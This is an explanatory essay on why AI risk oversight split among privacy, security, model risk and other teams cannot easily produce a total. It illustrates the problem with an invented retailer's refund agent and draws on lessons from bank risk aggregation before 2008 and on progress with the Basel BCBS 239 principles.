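# Aggregating AI risk across separate oversight functions: what banking supervision teaches

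## How oversight of AI is divided inside an organisation

AI risk oversight is the work of finding, checking and limiting the harm that an organisation's AI systems could do to the organisation or to other people. Large organisations usually divide this work among several oversight functions, each responsible for one kind of risk or control: privacy, security, legal, procurement, model risk (the checking of statistical models that a business relies on), safety and audit. Many of these teams are older than the AI systems they now review, and they brought their own questions, forms and records from their earlier work.

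The division causes little trouble until someone asks about the organisation as a whole. A board may want to know how many AI systems the company runs, how much it could lose through them, and what would stop working if one supplier failed. Each function can answer for its own part, but nobody can answer for the whole organisation unless their answers can be combined. The easiest way to check this is to follow a single system through its reviews.

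### One refund agent, six reviews

Calder is an invented company, a large retailer that also lends to its customers through a store card. Its customer-service department has bought an AI agent, a system in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and either pays the refund or passes the case to a person. It can pay up to $200 without approval. The software comes from a supplier and sends its requests to a large language model that another firm hosts.

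| Function | What the team asks | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Which personal data does the agent read, and on what legal ground? | An impact assessment for "customer contact handling" | How much money the agent can pay out |
| Security | Which systems can the agent reach, and how could an attacker misuse it? | An application entry with access rights | Whether a refund within those rights was correct |
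| Procurement | Is the supplier sound, and who bears a loss? | A contract, under the supplier's name | The firm whose model the supplier uses |
| Legal | Do consumer law and Calder's own terms allow this? | A memo of advice | Changes to the agent since the memo |
| Model risk | Does the system produce an estimate that Calder relies on? | Nothing | The agent |
| Internal audit | Did the other teams follow their procedures? | A report on a sample of cases | Anything missing from the lists it samples |

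The entry for model risk is empty because of what the team's rules cover. Calder's model risk team borrowed those rules from American banking, where the current text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators. The regulators define a "model" as a complex method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", which is already an awkward fit for an agent that answers complaints. In a footnote, they exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". A team that follows the text as written will therefore not list the agent. It is free to do so, however, because the guidance is not binding and the regulators say that a bank's own risk management should settle the controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. The gap may be temporary. In *Model Risk Management* (2026),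 a bulletin announcing the guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

Besides leaving a gap in a list, this arrangement means that the people at Calder best trained to look for a weakness shared across systems never see the refund agent. Those people work in model risk, which has an explicit tradition of looking across systems. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators describe sound practice as assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate". They trace aggregate risk to dependencies among models, common data and assumptions, and anything else that could adversely affect several models at once.

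Supervisors divide AI oversight in a similar way. An OCC (2026) framework for examining banks' use of advanced AI, including in customer service, has sixteen components. It covers model risk, privacy, compliance, vendors, cybersecurity and internal audit under separate headings.

A single accident can fall under several oversight functions. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent researcher's design for governing AI in large companies, describes a customer-support agent much like Calder's. The agent might retrieve a superseded policy, draw on a stored memory that a different team wrote, use a tool with wider permissions than the employee it is helping, or skip an approval step. Its logs might also lack the detail needed to reconstruct the case. All this could happen even if the model did exactly as instructed. This is a thought experiment, and Sure gives no count of such failures, but it shows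 how one bad refund can involve customer service, privacy and security while each team's file on the agent remains accurate.

### Specialism and silos

This does not mean that Calder should merge its six teams. The American regulators want reviewers to provide "effective challenge", which they say requires relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get things changed. A data protection lawyer and an engineer who knows how attackers get into payment systems share little expertise, so one general AI team would probably ask shallower questions than either.

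Specialised oversight functions become silos when nobody can match one function's records to another's. A simple test is to pick a system from the privacy team's list and try to find it on the security team's list. At Calder, privacy filed the agent under the activity, security under the application's name, and procurement under the supplier, with no shared identifier. Someone who already knows the agent could match the entries from memory, but a new chief risk officer or a board member could not, even with all three lists.

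Specialists can keep their separate skills and still work from a common process. At Mastercard, for example, AI initiatives in every department go through one risk assessment. A core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists runs it and calls in others as the risks require, such as an intellectual property lawyer. A council of senior leaders reviews anything that looks high-risk. This is Mastercard's own account, from a case study in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, wrote with Credo AI, a software vendor. The assessment deals with initiatives one at a time. A common process gives a company one list to work from, but the company still has to add up the risks on it.

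### The three lines

Companies commonly arrange their teams in three layers, which risk managers call the three lines, or the three lines of defence. Business units, the first line, run the product and own its risks. Risk and compliance teams, the second, advise the business units, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, the third, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, so that managers cannot easily soften its findings. For the refund agent, the customer-service department owns the risk, teams such as privacy and model risk challenge the department, and the auditors check that this happened.

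The origins of the three lines of defence scheme are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the first explicit mention to 2003 and finds that the scheme became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when bank regulators began to recommend it. It is now common well beyond banking. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals that Schuett cites, 75% said that their organisation followed it, though this figure excludes people who had never heard of it. As of 2022, however, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted it.

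Adoption is poor evidence that the scheme works. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the three lines reduce risk and found none. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. For example, in a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics whom Schuett reviews argue that business units are rewarded for taking risks, that the teams meant to challenge them often lack the skill or independence to do so, and that those teams may not realise they see only what the business unit chooses to show them. Another criticism is that several layers of responsibility can lead everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with the risk.

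The boundaries have also blurred. The Institute of Internal Auditors published a new version of the scheme in July 2026, among its *Statements of Position*, that gives the second line the job of providing expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The risk commentator Norman Marks objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that half the company now fits this description. Information security does first-line work when it designs and operates controls, but it also advises and challenges other people about their controls.

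The larger difficulty for anyone who wants a total is that the three lines do not require the privacy, security and model risk teams to keep records that match. The lines separate owning a risk from challenging it and from checking it, but these teams all sit within the second line. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), an Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) newsletter for boards, warns that siloed information makes enterprise-wide risks harder to detect and recommends that the functions coordinate their reporting. Yet the July statement, which the newsletter quotes, describes such integration as "not a structural requirement", so a company can follow the three lines and still be in Calder's position.

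### Forty deployments, four lists

An AI deployment is a configuration of model, tools, permissions and data that an accountable owner has put to a stated use. The refund agent is one deployment. If Calder's personnel department uses the same language model to draft job advertisements, that is another. An inventory lists the deployments an organisation knows about and records specified facts about each.

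Calder runs 40 deployments and has no single inventory. Four of its functions keep lists of their own:

- privacy has 18 entries;
- security has 15;
- model risk has 8;
- procurement has 20.

Together the lists have 61 entries, but these cover only 32 deployments because many appear on more than one list. The other 8 deployments are on no list. They are the kind that can arrive without a purchase or a review, such as an AI feature that a supplier switched on in software Calder already had. Sure describes the same pattern in general terms, saying that departments adopt AI tools independently and the company may end up not knowing which systems exist.

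The figures 32 and 40 are available only because Calder is invented. An employee who had the four lists but no means of matching their entries could work out only that they describe between 20 and 61 deployments. The total would be 20 if every entry on the three shorter lists repeated one of procurement's, and 61 if no entry repeated another. The employee would also learn nothing from the lists about the 8 deployments that are on none of them.

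Of the 40 deployments, 24 call the same hosted language model, some directly and some, like the refund agent, through a supplier's product. None of the four teams records this either. Privacy files its entries by activity, security by application, procurement by supplier, and model risk by the estimate each system produces.

Exposure is what an organisation could lose, or the harm it could cause, if a particular thing fails. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and a fault makes it pay the full $200 every time, Calder would lose at most $200,000 for each day that nobody noticed. If the fault instead made the agent pay nothing, Calder would lose almost nothing at first, but up to 1,000 customers a day would go without money they were owed, and that harm is also part of the exposure. Exposure also depends on what fails. A failure of the agent affects one deployment, while a failure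 of the hosted model could affect 24 at once. A concentration is a set of many exposures that depend on the same thing, whether a borrower, a vendor or a model.

Risk aggregation means defining, gathering and combining risk data so that an organisation can compare its total risk with what it is willing to accept. Adding up Calder's lists would not achieve this, because the total would include 29 surplus entries, miss 8 deployments, and count entries without measuring the loss each could cause. A board needs a consolidated view, which is a single account of risk that covers all units, subsidiaries and types of risk, with the overlaps removed and the gaps stated. Calder cannot state its gaps because none of its teams knows that the 8 missing deployments exist.

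### How common divided ownership is

Surveys suggest that Calder's arrangement is ordinary, at least in terms of ownership. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide about AI in their organisations. When asked who would bear ultimate responsibility for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. Fifty-six percent could not say how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident.

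In the spring of 2024 the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, and asked among other things which function had primary responsibility for AI governance. Respondents named privacy (22%), legal and compliance (22%), IT (17%), data governance (10%), ethics and compliance (6%) and security (5%). The IAPP grew out of the privacy profession, which may have raised privacy's share. More than half of respondents expected the privacy function to become more involved, and the same was true of legal and compliance, security and IT. Only 39% had a committee that dealt with AI governance.

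In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, 72% of firms said that their executive leadership was accountable for AI uses, but most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. The sample was small, with 118 respondents across six sectors, according to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

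These surveys show that ownership of AI is commonly divided, but not how many organisations are unable to produce a total, because respondents cannot report deployments they don't know about. All the answers are self-reported. A respondent who does not know who is responsible for AI may work for a company that has settled the matter and told few people, and several respondents may share an employer. The British and IAPP answers also date from 2024, before many organisations had agents to govern. One IAPP figure points the other way, since only 15% of respondents listed a siloed AI governance team among their difficulties. But a team can work well with others and still keep records that nobody can match to theirs, and 27% of the same respondents complained that AI risk management was poorly integrated with the rest of risk management.

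Banks are the natural comparison because they also split the oversight of risk among specialist teams and business lines, and in 2008 many of them could not quickly say how much they stood to lose if a single counterparty failed. Their supervisors have since set out what a consolidated view of risk requires and have spent more than a decade checking which banks can produce one, so banking offers evidence on the remedy as well as the problem.

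## What banks could not add up before 2008

In the years before 2007, American lenders gave large numbers of mortgages to people with weak credit records, known as subprime borrowers. Banks packaged the loans into securities and sold them to investors, but kept some. When the securities lost much of their value in 2007, several of the world's largest banks learned that they stood to lose more on American mortgages than their managers had realised. These banks had risk managers, limits and daily reports for each line of business, but the reports could look reassuring while the bank as a whole was in danger.

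### One risk on four desks

Marlow is an invented bank. Like most large banks, it is divided into desks, which are teams that each handle one kind of business and have their own limits and reports. Four of its desks have taken on American mortgage risk in different forms.

Marlow's lending desk has lent $2 billion to a mortgage company, which pledged mortgages worth $2.2 billion as collateral. Marlow can sell the mortgages if the company does not repay, so the desk records this as a fully secured business loan.

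The trading desk owns $5 billion of securities that pay out as homeowners repay their mortgages. Rating agencies, which grade debts by how likely they are to be repaid, gave these securities their top grade, AAA. The desk considers them very safe and thinks it could sell them quickly.

The derivatives desk owns another $4 billion of such securities, but has also bought protection from an insurer through a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the securities fail. The desk treats the two as cancelling out and reports no risk.

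Lastly, Marlow sponsors a separate company that holds $3 billion of mortgage securities and pays for them by borrowing for a few weeks at a time. The holdings of this off-balance-sheet vehicle do not appear in Marlow's accounts, although Marlow has promised to step in if the vehicle's lenders stop lending.

Each desk can defend its own position, but a steep fall in American house prices could reduce the value of the collateral, drive away buyers of the securities, bankrupt the insurer and frighten the vehicle's lenders within the same few months.

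Gross exposure is the full amount that depends on something, before subtracting any protection. Net exposure is what remains after subtracting collateral, offsetting positions and hedges (contracts or holdings meant to gain when the main position loses). The table shows both for Marlow, in billions of dollars. The last column assumes that mortgages and the securities built on them lose 20% of their value, the mortgage company and the insurer fail, and Marlow has to take over the vehicle's holdings at their old price.

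| Desk | Gross exposure | Net exposure, as reported | Loss in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 2.0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Trading | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Derivatives | 4.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Off-balance-sheet vehicle | 3.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Whole bank | 14.0 | 5.0 | 2.64 |

In the bad case, a 20% fall costs Marlow $2.64 billion, but a manager who saw only the net figures would expect a loss of $1 billion.

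Gross figures can also mislead. If the insurer is sound, the derivatives desk has passed on its risk, but a report of gross exposure alone would make it look as exposed as a desk with no insurance. A net figure is only as reliable as the insurance behind it, so managers need to see both gross and net exposure.

The same choice arises with AI. If Calder, the retailer in the previous section, rated each deployment after allowing for human review, most might look safe. The ratings would not show how many deployments relied on the same few reviewers.

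### Eleven firms in late 2007

Supervisors began comparing banks while losses were still growing. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) covers eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. The group, drawn from seven agencies in five countries, chose firms that competed in the same markets but had fared differently. It sent them a long questionnaire, met their senior managers in November 2007 and published its findings in March 2008.

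Most of the losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debts divided into layers. Losses fall on the lowest layer first, so the top layer, called super-senior, loses money only after the layers beneath it are gone. Some firms had decided to keep large amounts of this top layer, and several found that their total exposure to subprime mortgages was larger than they had first recognised.

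The firms that fared better had shared information more widely. Some had spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while that was still affordable. Some used what their consumer-lending businesses knew about rising defaults to decide how much risk their CDO businesses should take. At other firms, managers in one business noticed that lending standards were slipping, while managers in another, unaware of this, kept buying loans that were probably getting worse.

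Hedging also worked better when a firm planned it around its combined position across all its businesses. When each business hedged on its own, different traders relied on the same hedge without coordinating. Some firms had bought protection from specialist insurers that were heavily exposed to subprime mortgages, so the insurers weakened just as the banks needed them, a problem bankers call wrong-way risk.

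Several firms had measured hedged positions in a way that hid their size. They assigned zero risk to a bond paired with a credit default swap on the same bond, assuming that the two prices would keep moving together as they had before. After the losses, several firms told the supervisors that returning to simple limits on the face value of their holdings was useful, because these limits do not depend on assumptions about how prices will move.

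Besides having better totals, the stronger firms made their own estimates of what complex securities were worth, while weaker firms relied on the rating agencies. The stronger firms also charged each business for the cash it might need in a crisis. Some had avoided certain businesses altogether, such as holding loans to package into CDOs, because the possible need for cash outweighed the likely profit.

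The supervisors cautioned that they had not covered every major firm, that their conclusions were judgments based mainly on discussions with the firms, and, most importantly in their view, that the turmoil was not over. They said only that the practices they described "may be associated with" better or worse results.

### UBS

The Swiss bank UBS lost more than most of its competitors, and its case is unusually well documented. In April 2008 it published a report to shareholders on its write-downs (reductions in the recorded value of its assets), summarising an inquiry its regulator had required. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) explains that the regulator then carried out its own investigation and confirmed the bank's main conclusions. By mid-2008 the write-downs had reached about $42.8 billion. The regulator found that UBS had not known the extent or nature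 of its exposure until the beginning of August 2007.

The exposure had built up in several places. The largest was the CDO desk in UBS's investment bank, which held about $50 billion of super-senior CDOs. Those holdings alone accounted for $21.7 billion of the write-downs. The desk had kept many of them from CDOs it had put together itself. Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* quotes the shareholder report as saying that UBS bought $20.8 billion of the total from other firms.

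The investment bank also held loans and securities waiting to be packaged, mostly without hedges. Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment unit that UBS had set up inside the group, followed similar strategies and produced about 22% of the write-downs. Even the desk managing the bank's spare cash had put $30 billion into securities backed by American consumer and property debt, including home loans. It expected to be able to sell them within a month at an acceptable price, but this proved unrealistic, and UBS wrote them down by almost $2 billion.

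Senior managers never received a concise overview of the total. They received only net figures, which left out any position a desk treated as fully hedged. The super-senior CDOs were also missing from key risk reports because UBS's risk systems treated AAA-rated CDOs as adding nothing to value-at-risk. UBS relied heavily on this estimate of how much a position could lose over a given period in normal conditions.

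Some of the hedges covered very little. For its largest group of super-senior CDOs, UBS typically bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, because past price movements suggested that losses would go no further. The desk then "considered the position as fully hedged", according to the shareholder report that Salmon quotes. If a $1 billion holding lost 20% of its value, this protection would pay $20 million to $40 million, and UBS would lose the other $160 million to $180 million on a position that its net reports had shown as zero. By the end of 2007, this group of trades had produced about 63% of the super-senior losses.

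The approval process did not catch the build-up either. UBS approved these transactions one at a time, sometimes after the desk had already acquired the CDOs, and most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that a review of the whole business might have led to such a limit. As of August 2007, UBS had CHF 173.8 billion of positions that would lose money if the American mortgage market fell and CHF 66.1 billion that would gain. The difference is CHF 107.7 billion, but it fairly measures the danger only if the second group gains as fast as the first loses.

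After Dillon Read's losses, internal audit told a group risk committee at UBS that AAA-rated CDOs could deteriorate much more suddenly than other AAA debt. The committee did ask for an analysis of whether the investment bank was running similar risks, but the results, known inside the bank as the "Deep Dive", were ready only after the crisis had broken out.

Rules about what counted as risk were the main reason UBS did not see its largest positions. The bank's computers were struggling with the volume of trades, and it had been slow to improve them, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission said that this did not cause the write-downs. The systems produced plenty of information, and faster computers following the same rules would still have left those positions out.

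### Twenty firms after Lehman

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, banks urgently needed to know how much they could lose if other firms failed too. A large bank may have thousands of financial contracts with one counterparty, the firm on the other side of the contracts. These contracts are spread over many desks and subsidiaries, and the bank has to combine them to calculate what that firm's failure would cost.

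In late 2007, managers told the Senior Supervisors Group that their systems could generally produce complete and accurate figures for a particular counterparty with a delay of one business day. The group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) is less reassuring. For this report, supervisors asked twenty large firms to rate themselves against 188 recommendations and observations from five studies published during 2008, then interviewed fifteen of the firms.

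Many firms could not total their exposures to other financial institutions within hours. Two-thirds rated themselves only partially aligned with the recommendation that they be able to estimate those exposures, and their concentrations in each asset class, that quickly. One firm could add up its exposure to a single large counterparty within a day, but at times in the autumn of 2008 it needed figures for a dozen or more. If it could work on only one at a time, it would have needed almost two weeks to finish.

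Some firms also had "off-line" trades that their main exposure model did not capture. These trades made up a disproportionately large share of the measured exposure to counterparties, so a total that left them out could be badly wrong. Firms relied heavily on staff to compile data by hand, and many had grown through mergers without combining their systems. One firm reported that its data had never included certain products and lines of business.

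The supervisors thought the firms had rated themselves too highly, partly because some claimed full credit for improvements they had only planned or half finished. All twenty firms said they were fully aligned on internal coordination and communication, but only seven said so about identifying concentrations. The perfect scores on coordination are questionable so soon after the crisis, although a firm can coordinate well and still lack the figures it needs to identify concentrations. The supervisors did not validate individual answers, but they considered the ranking of strong and weak areas broadly right.

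This second review is good evidence that firms could not produce totals quickly. It does not estimate how much money any firm lost as a result, and some of the worst damage in 2008 had other causes.

### Would better data have prevented the losses?

Short-term funding caused much of that damage. Many firms had borrowed overnight or for a few weeks to buy assets they could not sell quickly. In March 2008 lenders refused to keep funding the investment bank Bear Stearns, even against collateral, and it had to sell itself to a rival. Even a perfect list of its exposures would not have obliged lenders to continue. Better totals could still have helped earlier, since the supervisors' first review found that some firms' emergency funding plans omitted the off-balance-sheet vehicles they might have to rescue.

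Both reviews also describe risks that people had chosen to take. In the first, the Senior Supervisors Group found that some firms recognised the growing risks and reduced them, some recognised and accepted them, and others did not fully recognise them in time. Better data would have helped the last group most. In the second, it criticised fragmented technology, but also boards that would not set or keep to an acceptable level of risk, pay schemes that rewarded revenue with little regard to risk, and firms that gave traders more status than the people meant to control them.

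UBS partly blamed its own pay system. According to the conclusions of its shareholder report, reproduced in the blog post *UBS and the pay problem* (2008), bonuses depended on revenue after staff costs, and UBS did not formally consider whether the earnings would last. The CDO desk earned fees of roughly 1.25% to 1.5% on CDOs built from riskier debt, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% on those built from safer debt. The desk also had an incentive to choose the thin 2–4% hedges because they cost less than full protection.

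Cheap funding had a similar effect. UBS lent to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, whatever they did with the money, so a desk could profit from a low-yielding CDO by holding a large amount of it. Meanwhile, the board had set the investment bank ambitious growth targets while keeping a conservative attitude to risk.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn higher bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. People in the business apparently believed that the positions were safe. Better data might therefore not have been enough, because a complete report could have shown senior managers $50 billion of AAA-rated, apparently hedged securities, and they might have found it reassuring.

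There is some evidence that they would have ignored a warning. UBS's senior managers knew the total size of the bank's balance sheet and had been discussing its rapid growth since 2005, but they did not introduce hard limits until the middle of 2007. In the second quarter of that year, the CDO desk disregarded its own internal analysis of the CDO market and bought billions of dollars more, according to CNN Money's *How UBS came undone* (2008), which summarises the shareholder report.

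Other evidence suggests that a total would have mattered. UBS repeatedly turned down its investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and for approval of certain large loans, so its senior managers could refuse a risk they could see. A total could also have come in time to help, because the super-senior holdings were still growing in the first half of 2007 and hedges remained affordable until the second quarter. If a report early that year had shown the gross amount, managers could have stopped the desk from adding to it, even if they could not have sold what it already held.

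A gross total would probably have reduced UBS's losses without preventing them. Its main advantage is that it would not have depended on the mistaken beliefs built into the other figures. Forty positions that each have a risk score of zero still add up to zero, however good the data. Face value is a crude measure, but $50 billion in one kind of security is large enough to make somebody ask what would happen if the rating were wrong. WealthBriefing's *UBS Cites Cultural Failings, Complacent Management In Probing New Report* says that UBS itself later listed the absence of balance-sheet limits and of an overall assessment of risk positions among the causes.

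Data and incentives are also hard to separate as causes. The thin hedge both raised the CDO desk's returns and took its positions out of the net reports. The Senior Supervisors Group said that projects to improve risk data across the industry had often fallen behind because firms gave them too little money and staff. It urged firms to reconsider the priority they gave to earning revenue over reporting and control. A bank that rewards revenue above all will probably have poor risk data, which makes it harder for anyone to object to how the revenue is earned.

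### What a comparison after the event can prove

The claim that a consolidated view protects a bank rests largely on the first review, which compared firms' practices after their losses were known. This is weak evidence of causation, because knowing the outcomes could have influenced both the supervisors' judgments and the accounts of the managers they interviewed. A manager whose firm had avoided heavy losses might easily remember its discussions as more open and far-sighted than they had seemed at the time.

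A sample of eleven firms is also too small to isolate the effect of any one practice. The stronger firms tended to share information, value securities independently, control their funding and have senior managers with experience of financial markets. Any of these could explain most of their better performance, as could a decision to stay out of CDOs for unrelated reasons. The supervisors acknowledged that business strategy and appetite for risk had affected the results.

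Comparing stronger and weaker firms can also miss causes that all of them shared. If every bank paid its traders for revenue, pay could not explain why one bank lost more than another, but it might still explain why so many lost so much. The fact that information differed between the stronger and weaker firms therefore does not by itself show that information mattered more than incentives.

Finally, the first review measured success only up to the end of 2007. By the second review, most major financial institutions had needed assistance, including support from governments and central banks. The supervisors did not publish a firm-by-firm comparison, so outsiders cannot check whether the firms they had praised got through 2008 better than the rest.

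The reviews do show that some firms spotted the danger in 2006 and acted on it, so it was possible to see it with the tools of the time. The UBS investigation traces how the bank's own reporting rules hid its largest source of loss from its senior managers. Neither finding shows how much a better system would have saved the average bank. A fairer test would be to rate banks' risk data before a crisis and then compare their losses. Supervisors had no common international standard for rating this data until January 2013, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world, published the principles known as BCBS 239.

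## The Basel principles on risk data and how far banks have met them

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), also known by its serial number, BCBS 239, contains fourteen principles. Eleven cover how banks should gather risk data and report it to their boards, and three cover how supervisors should check that they do. The Committee wrote them first for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world financial system, and gave those already designated until January 2016 to comply.

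The Committee cannot make law. Each country decides whether to make the Committee's standards binding, and some never did so with BCBS 239, although all of them support it.

### What a bank must be able to do

The first two principles cover governance and infrastructure, which many banks had neglected before the crisis. Principle 1 makes the board and senior managers responsible for approving and paying for the bank's risk data arrangements. They must also know where the arrangements fall short, such as which subsidiaries are missing from the total or how much of it employees compile by hand. Before a bank agrees to buy another, it must examine the other bank's risk data, and its board must consider how the deal would affect the buyer's own data.

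Principle 2 deals with databases and computer systems. A bank needs common identifiers or naming rules for legal entities, counterparties, customers and accounts, so that two desks dealing with the same insurer record it in the same way. The Committee allows a bank to keep several databases if it has reliable software to reconcile them, which means comparing their entries and explaining any differences. Calder's four lists of AI deployments would meet neither the naming requirement nor the reconciliation requirement.

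The next four principles concern aggregation itself:

- **Accuracy and integrity (Principle 3).** To avoid the hand-compiled figures of 2008, the Committee wants the process to be largely automated, with controls as strong as those over the bank's accounts and a dictionary that gives each term one meaning throughout the bank.
- **Completeness (Principle 4).** A bank must include every material exposure, including the off-balance-sheet ones that some firms had missed, and be able to sort the data by business line, legal entity, asset type, industry and region.
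- **Timeliness (Principle 5).** After the delays of 2008, the Committee wants banks to be able to produce figures for their critical risks rapidly in a crisis, though it sets no number of hours.
- **Adaptability (Principle 6).** A regular report answers only the questions that somebody foresaw. A bank must also be able to answer new ones, such as how much it has lent in a given list of countries, across all its businesses, on a given date.

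These aims can conflict, since a figure due this afternoon may be less complete than one due next week. The Committee expects banks to meet all of them together and accepts compromises only in exceptional cases, such as an urgent request about an unfamiliar risk. Decision-makers should then know what the bank has given up. The Committee does not ask banks to express every kind of risk on one scale, but the board must be able to see how the bank calculated each total.

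Principles 7 to 11 cover risk reports and address failures like the misleading net reports at UBS. Reports must match the underlying data, cover every material risk, be clear to their readers, arrive often enough and reach the right people. They should also show growing concentrations, compare exposures with the bank's limits and risk appetite, and include forecasts. If the reports do not give the board what it needs, the board should say so.

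### Whether the principles would have caught UBS's losses

Several of these rules would have helped UBS. Principle 4 would have required it to be able to combine its scattered American mortgage holdings by asset type. The Committee also applies the principles to the models behind a bank's reports, including value-at-risk, and wants an independent check that the whole process suits the bank's risks. A good reviewer should have questioned the rule that AAA-rated CDOs added nothing to value-at-risk.

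The principles still allow the same mistake. A bank may leave out information that is not material, and the Committee defines material information as anything that would have influenced decision-makers. UBS's managers believed that the CDOs were safe, so they could have applied this test honestly and still left them out. The Committee makes such a mistake less likely by telling banks to consider the type of risk and its possible future effects as well as the size of an omission. But the principles do not require a bank to report gross exposure alongside net exposure. A bank could probably satisfy an examiner on all eleven principles while its managers were wrong about which positions were dangerous.

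### Fire drills

The last three principles are for supervisors, who had found in 2009 that firms rated themselves too generously. Under Principle 12, supervisors review each bank's compliance themselves. Under Principle 13, they can order a bank that falls short to fix its problems, demand an outside review, limit the bank's growth or hold up an acquisition. They can also impose a capital add-on, which makes the bank fund itself with more of its shareholders' money so that it can absorb larger losses. Under Principle 14, supervisors in different countries should share their findings.

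Supervisors may also run a fire drill, in which they ask a bank for figures on a chosen risk at short notice. Suppose that on a Monday morning a supervisor asks Marlow, the invented bank, for the whole bank's gross and net exposure to the insurer that sold it its credit default swaps. The figures must be as of the previous Friday and are due by Tuesday evening. Marlow's staff have to find every contract with the insurer, including any that a desk recorded under a subsidiary's name, remove duplicates and state what is missing. The supervisor learns how long this takes and can later compare the answer with a slower, more careful count.

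A review of policies and committees can show whether a bank has the arrangements that should let it produce a total, but only a drill tests whether it can produce one. Each drill covers only one question, though, and a bank that knows the question in advance can prepare for it.

By 2019 supervisors had used fire drills on some banks, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020). Three years later only some jurisdictions were using them, and the Committee urged supervisors to consider using them more often. Some banks had found that regular drills helped them learn to balance speed, accuracy and coverage.

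### Three rounds of ratings

The Committee tracks progress by asking national supervisors to rate each bank from 1 to 4 on each principle. A 4 means the bank fully complies, and a 3 means only minor work remains. A 2 means the bank is "materially non-compliant" and needs to do significant work, and a 1 means it has not adopted the principle at all.

Three banks scored 4 on every principle in the 2017 assessment, but none did in 2019. That year, 23 of 34 banks expected to comply, fully or in large part, by the end of 2020, and another six by the end of 2021. These expectations were too optimistic. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports that in June 2022, more than six years after the deadline, only 2 of 31 banks fully complied with every principle, and no single principle had been fully met by all 31.

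Only two of the 31 banks scored 4 on all eleven principles, but this count makes the banks sound worse than they were, because it excludes a bank with ten 4s and a single 3. Most banks scored 3 or 4 across the principles. If every bank had an 80% chance of scoring 4 on each principle, and each score was independent of the rest, only about 9% of banks (0.8¹¹), or between two and three out of 31, would score 4 on all of them. Real scores are not independent, since poor computer systems lower several at once, but the example shows that very few banks may have perfect records even when the overall standard is fairly high.

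The trend is harder to excuse because most of the rise in average ratings between 2017 and 2022 came before 2019. After that, more banks fully met the principles on governance and on infrastructure, but the average for governance fell slightly because more banks scored 2 and one fell to 1. Timeliness and the accuracy of reports also got worse on average, and completeness and adaptability barely changed, even though banks had needed all of these abilities in the autumn of 2008.

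The Basel Committee suggests that some of the decline may have come from closer inspection, but does not estimate how much. Supervisors in some countries had begun to visit banks and examine their data in more depth, and the pandemic and other shocks had exposed previously unnoticed weaknesses. The Committee gave a similar explanation for downgrades in 2019, when banks had analysed their own data more thoroughly and widened their projects. The set of banks also changed slightly between rounds.

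The falling ratings are therefore weak evidence that banks' risk data deteriorated. But if supervisors found more problems because they looked harder, the earlier ratings were probably too high, and banks may have improved less since 2017 than it appears.

### Why banks fell behind

Much of the delay came from old computer systems. A large bank may have separate systems for each country, business and past merger, and replacing one can disrupt others that depend on it. Several banks also lacked a common taxonomy, an agreed set of categories for their data. If one subsidiary files a loan to a hotel developer under "property" and another files a similar loan under "leisure", the group's total for property will be too low even though both records are accurate.

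Another weakness was data lineage, the record of where a reported figure came from and how it was changed along the way. Several banks had only partial lineage in 2022. If Marlow's board were told that gross mortgage exposure was $11 billion when it was really $14 billion, complete lineage would let staff trace the total back and find that the off-balance-sheet vehicle had been left out. Otherwise, they might have to search every desk's system.

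Boards and managers made these technical problems worse. According to the Basel Committee, programmes to implement the principles were often underfunded, too narrow and received too little attention from senior leaders. In 2013 the Committee had warned that banks might slow the work down as memories of the crisis faded, because it is expensive and its benefits may come only in the long term.

Some banks considered themselves fully compliant even though they were running programmes, expected to last several years, to repair data problems throughout the bank. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly and treated their wider data problems as a separate matter. Other banks extended their programmes to financial reporting, new subsidiaries and new kinds of risk, which pushed back their completion dates.

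One bank that made progress, unnamed in the Committee's case studies, upgraded its main system to collect individual transactions from its subsidiaries and can now add them up for the whole group. Transactions are more useful than totals because staff can regroup them to answer a new question, but they cannot turn a subsidiary's total by industry into a total by country. The chief executive chaired monthly meetings on the project, and the board and supervisors also monitored it.

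### Europe and the 2026 newsletter

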